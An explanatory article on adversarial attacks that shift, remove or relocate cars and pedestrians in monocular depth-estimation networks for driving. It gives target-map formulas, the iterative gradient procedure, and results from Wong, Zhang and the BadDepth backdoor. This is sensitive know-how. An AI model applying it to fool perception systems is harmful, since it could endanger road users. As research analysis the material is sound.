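# Class-specific adversarial perturbations in monocular depth estimation for driving

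## Depth from a single image and how perturbations change it

Monocular depth estimation predicts the distance to the surface at each pixel from a single camera image. The result is a depth map, an array with one distance per pixel. Once trained, neural networks can do this for street scenes without a laser or a second camera. *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (Godard, Mac Aodha et al., 2018) presents the technique as an inexpensive complement to the laser scanners on self-driving cars.

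An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, usually small, computed to make a network err. In depth estimation, a class-specific perturbation alters the predicted distance of every object of one class, such as vehicles or people, and ideally leaves the rest of the depth map unchanged. An instance-specific perturbation does the same to a single car or pedestrian.

### Why one image does not fix distance

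A camera records directions and discards distances. An object of height H at distance Z appears in the image with height

h = f · H / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. Take f = 700, a round figure for illustration. A car 1.4 m tall at 14 m covers 70 pixels from top to bottom. A car half as big again in every dimension, 2.1 m tall and 21 m away, also covers 70 pixels. From that patch of the image alone nobody can tell which of the two is there.

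Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014) note in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* that infinitely many scenes could have produced any given image. Most of those scenes are implausible, such as a dollhouse that looks like a full-sized room, and a network can do well without allowing for them. The overall scale of the scene remains uncertain, however. On indoor photographs, their network had an error of 0.28, measured on the logarithm of depth. The error fell to 0.22 when they replaced the average log depth of each prediction with the true average, so roughly a fifth of it came from misjudging the overall scale.

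A network that receives one image has to rely on regularities in its training data to estimate depth. Cars come in a narrow range of sizes, roads are roughly flat, and the camera sits at a fixed height above them. If that height is 1.65 m and the road is level, the nearer of the two cars above touches the road about 83 pixels below the horizon and the farther one about 55 pixels below it, which is enough to tell them apart. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019) describe two rules, one based on size and the other on the point of contact with the road, in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* and then test which of them a network uses. Neither rule always holds. The contact rule, for example, gives a wrong distance on a slope or when the camera is mounted higher.

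### Disparity, and two ways to train a network

A second camera removes the ambiguity. Put it a distance B to the right of the first, facing the same way, and each point in the scene lands a little further left in its image. That shift is the disparity:

d = f · B / Z

With B = 0.54 m and the same focal length, the car at 14 m has a disparity of 27 pixels and the car at 21 m has a disparity of 18. Disparity is inverse depth times a constant, so it is large for near things and zero at infinity. Many depth networks output a similar quantity and then convert it to depth. The last layer of Monodepth2, the network of Godard and colleagues, gives each pixel a number σ between 0 and 1. The network converts σ to depth using D = 1/(aσ + b), with a and b set so that D stays between 0.1 and 100 units.

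The direct way to train such a network is supervised learning, which penalises the difference between the distances the network predicts from images and the measured distances. Eigen and colleagues did this for street scenes with readings from a laser scanner. The readings fall on irregularly spaced points, only in the lower part of the picture, so the training has to skip every pixel that lacks one.

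Monodepth2 is a standard example of self-supervised training, which needs no measured distances. When training on stereo pairs, the network predicts a depth map from one image. The training program uses those depths and the known position of the second camera to calculate where each pixel's surface should appear in the second image, then rebuilds the first image from the colours found there. With correct depths, the rebuilt image matches the original except at points that one camera cannot see. Errors in depth cause a mismatch because the colours come from the wrong places, and training adjusts the network to reduce that mismatch. The second camera is needed only during training.

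Video can replace the stereo pair, with the frames just before and after serving as the other views. The camera's movement between frames is then unknown, so a second network has to estimate it. The scale is also lost, because doubling both every depth and the distance the camera travelled leaves every pixel in the same place, so the rebuilt image and its error stay the same. Godard and colleagues therefore evaluate the video version by first scaling each predicted depth map so that its median matches that of the laser measurements. The stereo version needs no such correction and predicts in metres, because the known distance between the cameras fixes the scale. Anyone studying an attack that moves a car from 20 m to 18 m needs that fixed scale, because the 2 m change is meaningless without it.

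Video training has another weakness that particularly affects vehicles. A car that keeps pace with the camera hardly moves in the image, like a very distant object, so earlier networks could assign it infinite depth. Monodepth2 counters this by excluding from the training loss pixels that do not change between frames.

### The KITTI recordings

Most of these networks were trained on KITTI, a driving dataset described in *Vision meets Robotics*. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded it from a Volkswagen station wagon in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. The car carried two stereo pairs of cameras, mounted 1.65 m above the road with about 54 cm between the cameras in each pair, and a rotating laser scanner with a range of 120 m. The published raw recordings were all made in daytime, on five days in September and October 2011. The team still planned to add recordings at night and in rain and fog.

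Attacks on a class or an object require a record of which pixels belong to what, in addition to images and distances. KITTI's *Semantic and Instance Segmentation Evaluation* provides this for 200 training images, with another 200 for testing. Class labels mark a pixel as road, vehicle or person, while instance labels separate one car from the next. The 200 training images correspond to those of KITTI's 2015 stereo benchmark. Abu Alhaija, Mustikovela and colleagues (2017) had annotators outline the objects in all 200 images to the pixel for *Augmented Reality Meets Computer Vision*.

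Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, ran their outdoor experiments on these 200 scenes. They mainly attacked the stereo version of Monodepth2, which they chose because it predicts depth in metres. The model was trained on 23,488 KITTI stereo pairs and takes images reduced to 640 by 192 pixels. The setting is therefore narrow, with one region, one camera arrangement, daylight, and test pictures that closely resemble the training pictures.

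### Camera depth in vehicles on the road

Attack papers' introductions may not reflect how production vehicles use monocular depth estimation. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the technique "extensively applied in autonomous driving" in their abstract and repeat the claim in their introduction. They are more guarded only about particular manufacturers, writing that leading companies such as Tesla "have been exploring" its integration into production-grade driving systems and citing two videos of Tesla presentations.

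A 2024 statement about exploring a technique does not establish that the technique shipped, or what cars sold in 2025 or 2026 compute. It also does not establish whether a car that computes a depth map uses it directly for braking decisions or only alongside other sensors. *Towards Robust Driving Perception* (2026) continues research on self-supervised monocular depth for driving and cites Monodepth2, but it is not evidence of deployment either. Results against Monodepth2 are best read as results about a research network, and applying them to cars in traffic requires separate evidence.

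### Computing a perturbation

Training a network and attacking it both use the gradient of the network's error. In training, the image stays fixed and the program computes the gradient with respect to the network's weights, which is how much the error would change in response to a tiny change in each weight. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image. This gives one number for each colour value of each pixel. Its sign indicates whether raising that value would increase or reduce the error, and its size indicates how strong the effect would be.

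Wong and colleagues give the procedure in full. The attacker first fixes a target depth map, the false output that the network is to produce, and a perturbation bound ξ, the largest change allowed to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Then:

1. Start with a perturbation v of zero everywhere.
2. Add v to the image, run the network, and measure how far the predicted depth lies from the target.
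3. Compute the gradient of that difference with respect to v, and take a small step against it.
4. Clip v to the bound. With ξ = 0.02, a value of 0.027 becomes 0.02, a value of −0.031 becomes −0.02, and 0.006 stays as it is.
5. Go back to step 2, 500 times in all.

Using more than 500 steps made almost no difference in tests of up to 1,000. Computing the perturbation for one image took about 12 seconds on the graphics card used, and each perturbation is specific to its image.

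Such small changes suffice because their effects add up over many values. An image of 640 by 192 pixels with three colours holds 368,640 values. Suppose that raising any one of them from 0 to 1 changed the predicted distance of a car by 1 mm. If the effects add up, shifting every value by 0.02 in its favourable direction moves the car by more than 7 m. Real networks are not linear, so the attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

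The experiments used four bounds: 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. The largest is about five brightness steps out of the 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image. The smallest is about half a step, which is too fine for the 8-bit KITTI image files to store, so an attack at that bound has to reach the network as unrounded numbers. To check that people don't notice perturbations even at the largest bound, Wong and colleagues showed 28 people 40 pairs of images and asked whether the two in each pair were the same. Twenty pairs contained a perturbed image, and on average people detected one of them. The test used perturbations that rescaled or flipped the whole scene, and none aimed at a single class.

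All this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the network's weights and can compute exact gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and, by Wong and colleagues' definition, the training data. The attacker can then compute the perturbation on another network and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target network. Adding v to the pixel values also requires access to the image after the camera has taken it and before the network receives it, a level of control that painting a car doesn't give.

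### A real number for every pixel

The first work on adversarial perturbations dealt with classifiers, which output a label. An attacker can aim for any wrong label or a specific one, and the attack either succeeds or fails. A depth map at Monodepth2's resolution has 122,880 pixels, each with a real number, and the attacker can choose a separate target for each. Success is therefore a matter of degree, and the target can be subtle, such as making everything appear 5 per cent closer, or removing one car and filling in the road behind it.

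The difference between predicting distances and predicting classes also changes the attack method. Dense Adversarial Generation, an earlier attack, was designed for segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. It pushes the output away from the original answer while pulling it towards the target. This works for classes because the probabilities at a pixel sum to one, so whatever the true class loses, other classes gain. With distances, the push makes the prediction overshoot. If a car stands at 20 m and the target is 18 m, the reward for moving away from 20 m keeps growing at 17 m and at 12 m. Wong and colleagues kept only the pull. In their comparison on whole scenes moved 5 or 10 per cent nearer or farther, the older method consistently left larger errors at the same limit on perturbation size.

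They measure the attack's success by the absolute relative error (ARE), which is the absolute difference between predicted and target depth, divided by the target depth and averaged over all pixels. A low ARE means that the attack came close to its target. For example, in an image of two pixels, a network originally predicts 20 m for a pixel on a car and 40 m for one on the road. The attacker wants 18 m for the car and no change to the road. After the attack, the network predicts 18.9 m and 40.8 m. The error is 0.9/18, or 5 per cent, for the car pixel and 0.8/40, or 2 per cent, for the road pixel, so the ARE is 3.5 per cent.

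Benchmarks use the same formula to measure accuracy, with the laser-measured distance in place of the target. Godard and colleagues report that the stereo version of Monodepth2 scores 0.109 on KITTI, so without an attack its predictions differ from the true distance by about 11 per cent on average. An attack that changes a car's predicted distance by 10 per cent therefore causes a shift about as large as the network's usual error, but the attacker controls its direction.

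An ARE also needs to be compared with the ARE of the unperturbed prediction. In the two-pixel image, that prediction misses the target by 2/18 on the car and by zero on the road, an average of 5.6 per cent, so an attack that ends at 3.5 per cent has reduced the error by less than the figure suggests. The dilution gets worse as the object gets smaller. If the car fills 5 per cent of a full image and the average runs over every pixel, an attack that achieves nothing has an ARE of only 0.6 per cent. An ARE for a single class or object therefore means little unless the reader knows which pixels were averaged.

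## What makes an attack class-specific

An attack is class-specific if its target depth map differs from the network's original prediction only at the pixels of one class. In an instance-specific attack, the map differs only at the pixels of a single object. An attacker who wants every vehicle to appear 10 per cent closer computes the perturbation with the same procedure as one who wants the whole street to appear 10 per cent closer, but uses a different target map.

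Preserving the rest of the prediction matters as much as changing the target class. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives an example from segmentation. One perturbation erased safety-critical classes such as pedestrians and cars from all the example scenes, but the resulting segmentations did not look realistic, so it was not class-specific by the definition above. Another method removed only the cars or only the pedestrians and preserved the other classes.

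### Writing the target map

Wong and colleagues start from the network's own prediction f(x) for the image x, and from a mask M that holds 1 at the pixels of the chosen class and 0 elsewhere. To scale the distance of a class, they set the target to

dₜ = (1 − M) ∘ f(x) + (1 + α) M ∘ f(x)

where ∘ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the class M is 0, so the second term vanishes and the target equals the prediction. Inside the class the first term vanishes and the target is 1 + α times the prediction. They used α = −0.10 and −0.05 to bring objects closer and +0.05 and +0.10 to push them away.

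The classes follow the broad groups of Cityscapes, another street-scene dataset: construction, flat surfaces, humans, nature, sky, traffic signs and lights, and vehicles. The only difference is that a cyclist's bicycle counts as part of the human.

Scaling produces a slightly impossible scene. Suppose a car stands on a level road at 20 m and the target puts it at 18 m. The road under its tyres stays at 20 m, so the target map has a 2 m step where the tyres meet the road. If the camera is 1.65 m above the road, the only solid object that fits both the image and the new distance is a car nine-tenths the size, hanging 16.5 cm in the air. If the target distance were 22 m, the car would have to be a tenth larger and sunk 16.5 cm into the road. The attack's target is therefore a depth map slightly unlike those the network learned to produce.

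To remove an object, the attacker has to decide what the network should predict in its place. The formula keeps the prediction outside the mask and fills the hole from its edge:

dₜ = (1 − M) ∘ f(x) + M ∘ interp(contour(f(x), M))

Here contour takes the predicted depths along the mask's outline, and interp interpolates linearly between them across the hole. The outline must lie just outside the object, because interpolating from the object's own edge pixels would reproduce its original depth.

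How realistic the result is depends on the direction of interpolation, which the formula does not specify. Take a car 1.4 m tall at 12 m, on a straight, flat, empty road, seen by the camera of the earlier examples (f = 700 pixels, height 1.65 m). The road just below the car is at 12 m, and the road visible just above its roof is at about 79 m. Halfway up the car, interpolating from top to bottom gives about 46 m. Interpolating from left to right gives about 21 m, which is the actual distance of the road at that height in the image. Distance along a road does not increase linearly with height in the image, so vertical interpolation makes the road look too far away where the car was.

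Moving an object combines removal with creation. The attacker fills the hole at the old position, then writes the object's depths into a new one. Wong and colleagues describe this in words. In the same notation, with M′ for the shifted mask, S for the shift and r for the target map of the removal, it would be

dₜ = (1 − M′) ∘ r + M′ ∘ S(f(x))

Some objects were shifted sideways by about 8 per cent and others upwards by about 42 per cent, which made cars appear to fly. The target depth map then differs from the original prediction in two places, the object's old position and its new one. The image still shows the vehicle in its old position.

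Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, chose a blunter target:

dₜ = C · M + y ∘ (1 − M)

C is a fixed distance, 100 m in the main experiments, and y is the true depth from the dataset. The mask covers one car, pedestrian or rider whose average distance is below 50 m. Scaling preserves the relative depths within an object, so the bonnet of an oncoming car stays nearer than its windscreen. Using C instead gives every point on the object the same depth.

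The other difference is whether the target outside the mask is the true depth, y, or the network's own prediction, f(x). Using y means that the attack also pushes the network to correct its errors in the background. This uses up part of the limited perturbation, and the loss can then fall because the background has become more accurate, not only because the object has moved. In the version of KITTI that Zhang and colleagues used, depth measurements also cover only about 30 per cent of the pixels, so y is missing for most of the area that the attack should leave unchanged.

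A real attacker would not have the ground truth y. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) had already made this point about segmentation: the attacker can run the network, so the target has to come from its prediction. The paper's method of hiding a class is a direct forerunner of removal in depth maps. It keeps the predicted label at every pixel outside the class and gives each pixel inside it the label of the nearest pixel outside. Labels have to be copied this way because there is no label halfway between "road" and "building", but depths can be averaged, so Wong and colleagues could interpolate.

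The attacker also has to get the mask from somewhere. Metzen and colleagues took it from the output of the network under attack, which already labels the pixels. A depth network doesn't label pixels, so Wong and colleagues took their masks from the human annotation of the 200 KITTI scenes. Zhang and colleagues used Mask R-CNN, a separate network that outlines individual objects. An attacker working on new images would need something similar, and any part of a car outside the outline would keep its original distance in the target depth map.

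### One row of pixels by hand

For example, a network might predict depths of 20 m, 12 m, 12 m and 20 m for a row of four pixels. If the middle two belong to a car, the mask is 0, 1, 1, 0.

For a car 10 per cent closer, the middle targets are 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 m. For removal, the pixels on either side both have a depth of 20 m, so interpolation gives 20 m throughout. (If the right-hand pixel were at 26 m, interpolation would give 22 m and 24 m.) The loss at each pixel is the gap between prediction and target, divided by the target. For the closer car, this is 1.2/10.8 = 0.111 at each middle pixel and zero at the outer two. For removal, it is 8/20 = 0.4 at each middle pixel. The last row of the table adds the constant target of 100 m, assuming that the network's prediction for the road is correct.

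| Target | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Starting loss (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 20 m | 12 m | 12 m | 20 m | – |
| Car 10% closer | 20 m | 10.8 m | 10.8 m | 20 m | 0.056 |
| Car removed | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m | 0.200 |
| Car at a constant 100 m | 20 m | 100 m | 100 m | 20 m | 0.440 |

Removal starts 3.6 times as far from its target as the 10 per cent shift. The starting loss measures only this distance, and experiments are needed to show how hard it is to move a network's prediction that far. The measure is also slightly asymmetric because it divides by the target depth. In the table, the starting error on the car's own pixels is 11.1 per cent when the target is 10 per cent closer and 9.1 per cent when it is 10 per cent farther (13.2 m).

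### The loss, the step and the clip

Over a whole map, the loss of Wong and colleagues is the average of

|f(x + v) − dₜ| / dₜ

which is the ARE itself, so the attack minimises the same quantity that later measures its success. Each round applies

v ← v − η ∇ℓ

and then clips v to the bound ξ. Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. For each bound they picked the best of seven learning rates. Against Monodepth2 this was 0.1 for ξ = 0.002 and 5 for ξ = 0.02.

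In the four-pixel row, only the two car pixels determine the direction of the first step towards a closer car, because the road pixels already match their targets. But the network computes neighbouring depths from overlapping parts of the image, so a change that brings the car closer will usually disturb the road as well. From the second step on, the attack must also push the road depths back towards their targets, which competes with moving the car. Metzen and colleagues identify this competition as a difficulty peculiar to dense outputs, since a classifier has only one output. The attacker cannot choose the perturbation separately for each output pixel, and a change that helps one pixel may harm another.

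The form of the loss determines how strongly the attack is penalised for changing the depth of the road. If the loss is the absolute difference divided by the target depth dₜ, each pixel's gradient with respect to predicted depth has magnitude 1/dₜ, regardless of the size of its error. A car pixel with a target of 10.8 m has a gradient of 0.093 per metre, and a road pixel with a target of 20 m has a gradient of 0.05 per metre, even if the road has moved by only a centimetre. Zhang and colleagues used the L2 distance, which adds up squared differences, so the gradient grows with the error. A car pixel predicted at 20 m with a target of 100 m contributes 80², or 6,400, as much as 6,400 background pixels that are each 1 m off. Early in such an attack, unintended changes to the background therefore add very little to the loss compared with the car's error.

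Metzen and colleagues weighted the pixels of the hidden class by a factor ω and the remaining pixels by 1 − ω, whereas neither of the other two groups weighted the object and its surroundings separately. At ω = 1 the attack optimizes only for hiding the class, and at ω = 0 only for preserving the background. Without such a factor, the balance depends on how many pixels each region has, and a distant pedestrian has very few.

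The two depth attacks also differ in how each step uses the gradient. Wong and colleagues move each value of v in proportion to its gradient, so a pixel with little influence on the target barely changes. The methods that Zhang and colleagues adapted from image classification keep only the sign of the gradient. In the basic iterative version, every value with any influence on the target moves by one brightness level per round, so an attack on one car alters pixels all over the picture. The attack runs for 20 rounds and limits the change to 16 levels out of 255. That limit is about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, three times the largest bound in the experiments of Wong and colleagues.

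### Why DAG overshoots on depth

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) designed Dense Adversarial Generation (DAG), a segmentation attack that lowers the network's score for each pixel's original class while raising its score for a chosen wrong class. At each pixel, the attack subtracts the wrong-class score from the original-class score, and it minimises the sum of these differences over the pixels where the original class still has the highest score. It ends when no such pixels remain or after 200 rounds.

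Depth has no such finishing line. Take a car pixel that the network places at p = 12 m, with a target of 10.8 m, and use squared errors. Approaching the target means reducing (p − 10.8)². Leaving the original means increasing (p − 12)², so that term enters with a minus sign:

(p − 10.8)² − (p − 12)² = 2.4p − 27.36

The p² terms cancel, so the loss is linear in p, with a slope of 2.4. It falls from 1.44 at 12 m to −1.44 at the 10.8 m target and −15.36 at 5 m. Because the slope is constant, the attack keeps pushing the car's predicted depth nearer just as strongly after it passes the target, until it reaches the perturbation bound or the end of the network's output range. The first term alone, (p − 10.8)², has its minimum at the target.

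The size of the effect depends on the error measure. With plain absolute differences, the combination falls to −1.2 at the target and stays at that value for every shorter distance, so it neither pushes the prediction past the target nor corrects an overshoot.

One NeurIPS reviewer complained that Wong and colleagues' method differed from DAG only in its objective function. That description is fair, but the difference matters for depth estimation because the objective function determines whether the optimization is driven to stop at the depths the attacker wants. A class-specific attack needs this at the road pixels as much as at the car.

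### Where the image changes and where the depth changes

The perturbed region is the set of image pixels that the attacker changes, and the affected region is the set of depth-map pixels whose predicted depth changes as a result. Each region can cover the whole frame or only part of it, and all four combinations exist.

A small change to an image can replace its entire predicted depth map. In *BadDepth*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed this with a backdoor, which an attacker plants during training. They added a white patch to some training images and paired those images with one fixed false depth map. The trained network then produced that map for any image containing the patch. An attack can also change part of the image and affect only part of the map. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose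 and colleagues (2025) shone a computed pattern of light onto a real object, and parts of the object disappeared from the predicted scene.

| | Intended effect: whole depth map | Intended effect: part of the depth map |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker may change the whole image** | All distances in the scene 10% shorter (Wong and colleagues) | All vehicles 10% closer, the rest unchanged (Wong and colleagues) |
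| **Attacker changes part of the image** | A white patch calls up one fixed false depth map (Guo and colleagues) | Light projected onto an object makes parts of it vanish (Kusakabe and colleagues) |

In the bottom right cell, the two parts do not have to be the same. IPatch, an attack on segmentation networks, places a patch in one spot to change the labels somewhere else. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) used IPatch as a test, with the patch in the lower right corner of the image.

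It is tempting to describe a class-specific attack as confined to an object. The formulas support this only in a limited sense. M appears in the target map, and the standard attack uses it nowhere else. The only restriction on the perturbation is

‖v‖∞ ≤ ξ

which means that no value of v may exceed ξ in size. The restriction is the same for a pixel on the car, on the road and in the sky. What the attack confines is its intended effect. The actual effect can spread, since the loss penalises collateral change without forbidding it, and the perturbation may go wherever it helps. In the experiments of Wong and colleagues most of it gathered around the chosen object, but some lay scattered through the scene, far from the object.

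Confining the perturbation itself takes an additional constraint. To keep it on the object, the attacker requires

‖(1 − M) ∘ v‖∞ = 0

so that v is zero everywhere outside the mask. To keep it off the object, the requirement is ‖M ∘ v‖∞ = 0. Multiplying v by M, or by 1 − M, after every step enforces either one. Wong and colleagues tried both when removing objects and found that each could erase at least parts of some of them.

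An attacker who paints a car changes only the pixels inside the car's mask, while the standard attack may change every pixel in the image. A standard attack that alters only the car's predicted depth is therefore no evidence that changing only the car's pixels would have been enough.

### Universal attacks, patches and overlapping names

"Class-specific" and "instance-specific" describe the target map. "Universal" describes how many images a single perturbation applies to, and "patch" describes the form of the change to the input. Several of these terms can apply to the same attack.

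A universal perturbation, unlike those of Wong and colleagues, is a single pattern that works when added to many images, including ones the attacker has never seen. Metzen and colleagues built one that was also class-specific. They gave each training image its own target segmentation, with that image's pedestrians erased, and averaged the gradients over all the images before each step, so that the pattern was optimised for all the targets together. To keep it from fitting only the training images, they optimised a small tile and repeated it across the frame. The resulting pattern removed pedestrians from the segmentation of new images and left most of the rest unchanged. The attacker needs a mask to compute such a pattern but not to apply it.

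The universal attack on depth by Zhang and colleagues is not class-specific. It maximises the average error over whole depth maps, using 17,913 training images, and any change counts as success. The study also uses "targeted" to mean an attack on a chosen object. Elsewhere the word usually means that the attacker has chosen the output, whatever part of the image it concerns. In that sense, an attack that makes an entire street appear 10 per cent closer is targeted, but it is neither class-specific nor instance-specific.

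An adversarial patch fills one area with a visible pattern, usually without a small limit on how far each pixel may change, and can be printed and stuck to an object. Whether a patch attack is instance-specific again depends on the target. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, a 2025 review, describes patches designed around particular objects, with a search for the most effective area to cover. A similar attack covers the whole surface of a vehicle with a texture. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) uses such a texture against networks that compute depth from two cameras. Its "merging attack" blends the vehicle into the background depth, much as the removal target does for a single camera.

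BadDepth does not quite meet the definition of an adversarial perturbation, although it has a mask and a target map. In their main attack, Guo and colleagues put a plain white patch on one vehicle, set that vehicle's depth to zero in the training data and used a second network to fill in the missing depth. When a tenth of the training images were altered this way, the trained network missed the marked vehicle but still performed close to normally on clean images. The patch was not designed using gradients from the trained network. The attacker creates the weakness by supplying the training data, whereas the attacks of Wong and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues find weaknesses in networks that nobody has tampered with.

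## How far the depth of a class or object can be moved

Most of the figures on class-specific and instance-specific attacks still come from two 2020 studies. Wong and colleagues shifted the predicted depth of whole classes by 5 or 10 per cent and checked how closely the prediction matched the target. Zhang and colleagues tried to push single nearby objects out to 100 m and recorded how far they went. Neither paper cites the other, and their results need some conversion to be comparable.

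### Whole scenes as a yardstick

Rescaling the entire depth map was the easy case. Wong and colleagues tried to shift it by 10 per cent with Monodepth2 on the 200 KITTI scenes. The error started at 9.1 per cent for the farther shift and 11.1 per cent for the closer one. Perturbations at the smallest bound cut it to about 3 per cent, a reduction of between two-thirds and three-quarters. At the largest bound, 0.02, the error fell below about 0.5 per cent, a reduction of some 95 per cent.

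At that bound, perturbations could move a scene 30 per cent closer or farther with an error of about 1 per cent. Even at 45 per cent the average error stayed under 2 per cent, although results varied more from image to image. The smaller bounds reached their limits at smaller shifts, roughly 15 per cent for ξ = 0.002 and 20 per cent for ξ = 0.005. Past those points, each further 5 percentage points of scaling added about 4 percentage points of error. For shifts away from the camera, that is roughly the increase expected if the perturbation achieved none of the additional shift.

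For the larger shifts, Wong and colleagues found that moving a scene farther away generally left a lower error than moving it closer. Part of that difference may arise because the error is measured relative to the target depth. For a surface at 20 m, missing the target by 1 m gives an error of 3.8 per cent if the target was 26 m and 7.1 per cent if it was 14 m.

Doubling the shift from 5 to 10 per cent increased the perturbation, summed over the image, by only about 29 per cent. Replacing the depth map with its mirror image took twice as much perturbation as the 10 per cent shift. The perturbations were also almost additive. When Wong and colleagues added the perturbation for "10 per cent closer" to the one for "10 per cent farther", the two largely cancelled and the network's prediction returned close to the original.

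### One class at a time

Restricting the shift to one class made the attack harder, by an amount that depended on the class. The paper's main text gives these approximate errors but doesn't state the bound, which is presumably the largest, 0.02. The last column converts the errors into the share of the gap that the attack covered, assuming the errors are averaged over only the pixels the attacker wanted to move.

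| Target of the attack | Error for a 5% shift | Error for a 10% shift | Share of a 10% shift achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene (ξ = 0.02) | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | about 95% |
| Vehicles, nature | 0.5% | 1% | about 90% |
| People, traffic signs and lights | 3% | 6% | 34–46% |
| No attack, for comparison | 4.8–5.3% | 9.1–11.1% | 0% |

An error of 6 per cent is substantial compared with the bottom row. If the network places a pedestrian at 20 m and the attacker's target is 18 m, an error of 6 per cent leaves the prediction at about 19.1 m, a shift of 0.9 m out of the intended 2 m. If the target is 22 m, the prediction reaches about 20.7 m, roughly a third of the intended shift. For a vehicle at the same distance, with an error of 1 per cent, the prediction would end within about 20 cm of either target.

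These results depend on which pixels the error is averaged over. Wong and colleagues' formula for the error has no mask, so read literally it averages over every pixel in the image. That is hard to believe given the numbers. If people fill 2 per cent of an image, the whole-image error before the attack is only about 0.2 per cent. The attack minimises this error, so a final value of 6 per cent would mean it had made the error nearly thirty times larger. For 6 per cent to be an improvement, people would have to cover more than half the image. It is therefore much more likely that the error is averaged over the pixels of the class. The PyTorch implementation of the attack listed in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub topics*, an index of public software projects, should show which reading is correct.

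If the average is taken only inside the mask, which is the likelier reading, it doesn't measure changes to the road or buildings around it. Wong and colleagues say that altering one part of the scene without disturbing the rest is harder than rescaling all of it, but they don't report the size of the disturbance. The class average also combines near and far objects. Six per cent could mean that every pedestrian moved about 40 per cent of the way, or that a few large, nearby pedestrians moved all the way while many distant ones did not move.

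In the paper's supplement, Wong and colleagues write that attacks on single classes leave errors of about 2 to 6 per cent "even with large norms", meaning loose bounds on the perturbation. The upper end agrees with the main text, but the lower end is twice the 1 per cent given there for vehicles. "Large norms" may include the second-largest bound, 0.01, at which one would expect higher errors. The range may also be imprecise, since both statements are approximate readings of charts and no table gives the exact values.

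The ranking of classes in the supplement offers some help. People and traffic signs are again the hardest to move, and sky and nature are the easiest. Vehicles come in between, together with construction and flat surfaces, whereas the main text groups vehicles with nature. An error of 1 to 2 per cent for vehicles would fit both accounts reasonably well. The attack would then have covered somewhere between four-fifths and nine-tenths of the distance, so the main contrast survives: cars went most of the way to a target 10 per cent off, and people and traffic signs went less than half the way. (Why the classes differ is a separate matter, and the number of pixels each one fills may be part of it.)

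### Removing and relocating single objects

Wong and colleagues published pictures of removal but no numbers. In the pictures, cyclists and pedestrians disappear from the depth map and the road ahead looks clear. In one example, several people disappear while another pedestrian, on the right, remains. In another, a truck and a car disappear from the right side of a road but the cars in the middle remain, so the false depth map still shows a believable highway.

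In the relocation pictures, a cyclist shifted to the left appears directly in front of the camera car, and a truck shifted to the right appears to be in the wrong lane, like oncoming traffic. When the target position changed, the perturbation moved with it, concentrating on the object and on the place where the attacker wanted the object to appear.

These pictures show that the attack can succeed, but not how often it would remove a randomly chosen pedestrian at 15 m, or what share of the pedestrian's pixels would end up at the depth of the background. When a reviewer asked how the examples had been selected, Wong and colleagues replied that there were thousands of possible manipulations and that they had chosen representative samples by hand. Their reply was published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper.

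The nearest thing to a measurement comes from a different experiment, which replaced the whole predicted depth map with the map of another scene. In the predictions, cars vanished from some streets, and walls or vegetation appeared in others that had been open. The reply to the reviewers gives average errors for four such target scenes, all between 2.4 and 3.4 per cent at the largest bound. This is impressive control, since the original and target scenes differed greatly. But each average covers the entire image, so a car that remained in one corner would barely affect it.

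### Pushing nearby objects towards 100 metres

Zhang and colleagues did publish numbers for single objects. They used a much larger set of images, all 6,852 validation images of KITTI's depth dataset, with the constant 100 m target and the limit of 16 brightness levels described earlier.

They tested this on four networks with the same kind of decoder (the part that builds the depth map) but different backbones (the part that extracts features from the image). Three backbones were versions of ResNet, with 18, 50 and 101 layers, and one was VGG-16, an older design. The table gives the mean predicted depth inside the object's mask, in metres, for a single large step along the sign of the gradient and for the strongest iterative version, which takes 20 small steps and carries some of each step's direction into the next. The last column gives the highest value reached with any perturbation computed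 on one of the other three networks.

| Network attacked | No attack | One large step | 20 small steps | Best perturbation from another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.8 | 23.5 | 72.4 | 25.3 |
| VGG-16 | 20.6 | 24.6 | 76.5 | 27.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 20.8 | 25.3 | 79.8 | 35.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 21.3 | 31.1 | 56.7 | 25.6 |

An attacker with access to the network could make objects that were about 21 m away on average appear 57 to 80 m away. By the same measure as before, the attack achieved 74 per cent of the intended shift on ResNet-50 and 45 per cent on ResNet-101. The single large step achieved very little, although it changed nearly every pixel by the full amount permitted. The gradient at the original image is evidently a poor guide to how the network responds to changes that large, and most of the improvement came from recomputing the gradient after each small step.

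Zhang and colleagues point out that ResNet-50 was both the most accurate of the four networks and the easiest to fool, and they connect this with an earlier claim that better models are more vulnerable. Their results support that claim only weakly, because VGG-16 was less accurate than ResNet-18 on clean images, yet the attacks moved objects farther in its depth predictions.

They also took one black car, at an average depth of 11.4 m, and moved its estimated depth to various values between 4.4 m and 80.8 m. The attacker can therefore choose the direction of the shift and, within limits, the distance, but this result comes from one car in one image. The phrase "nearly arbitrary distance", which they use for the outward shifts, describes only that example.

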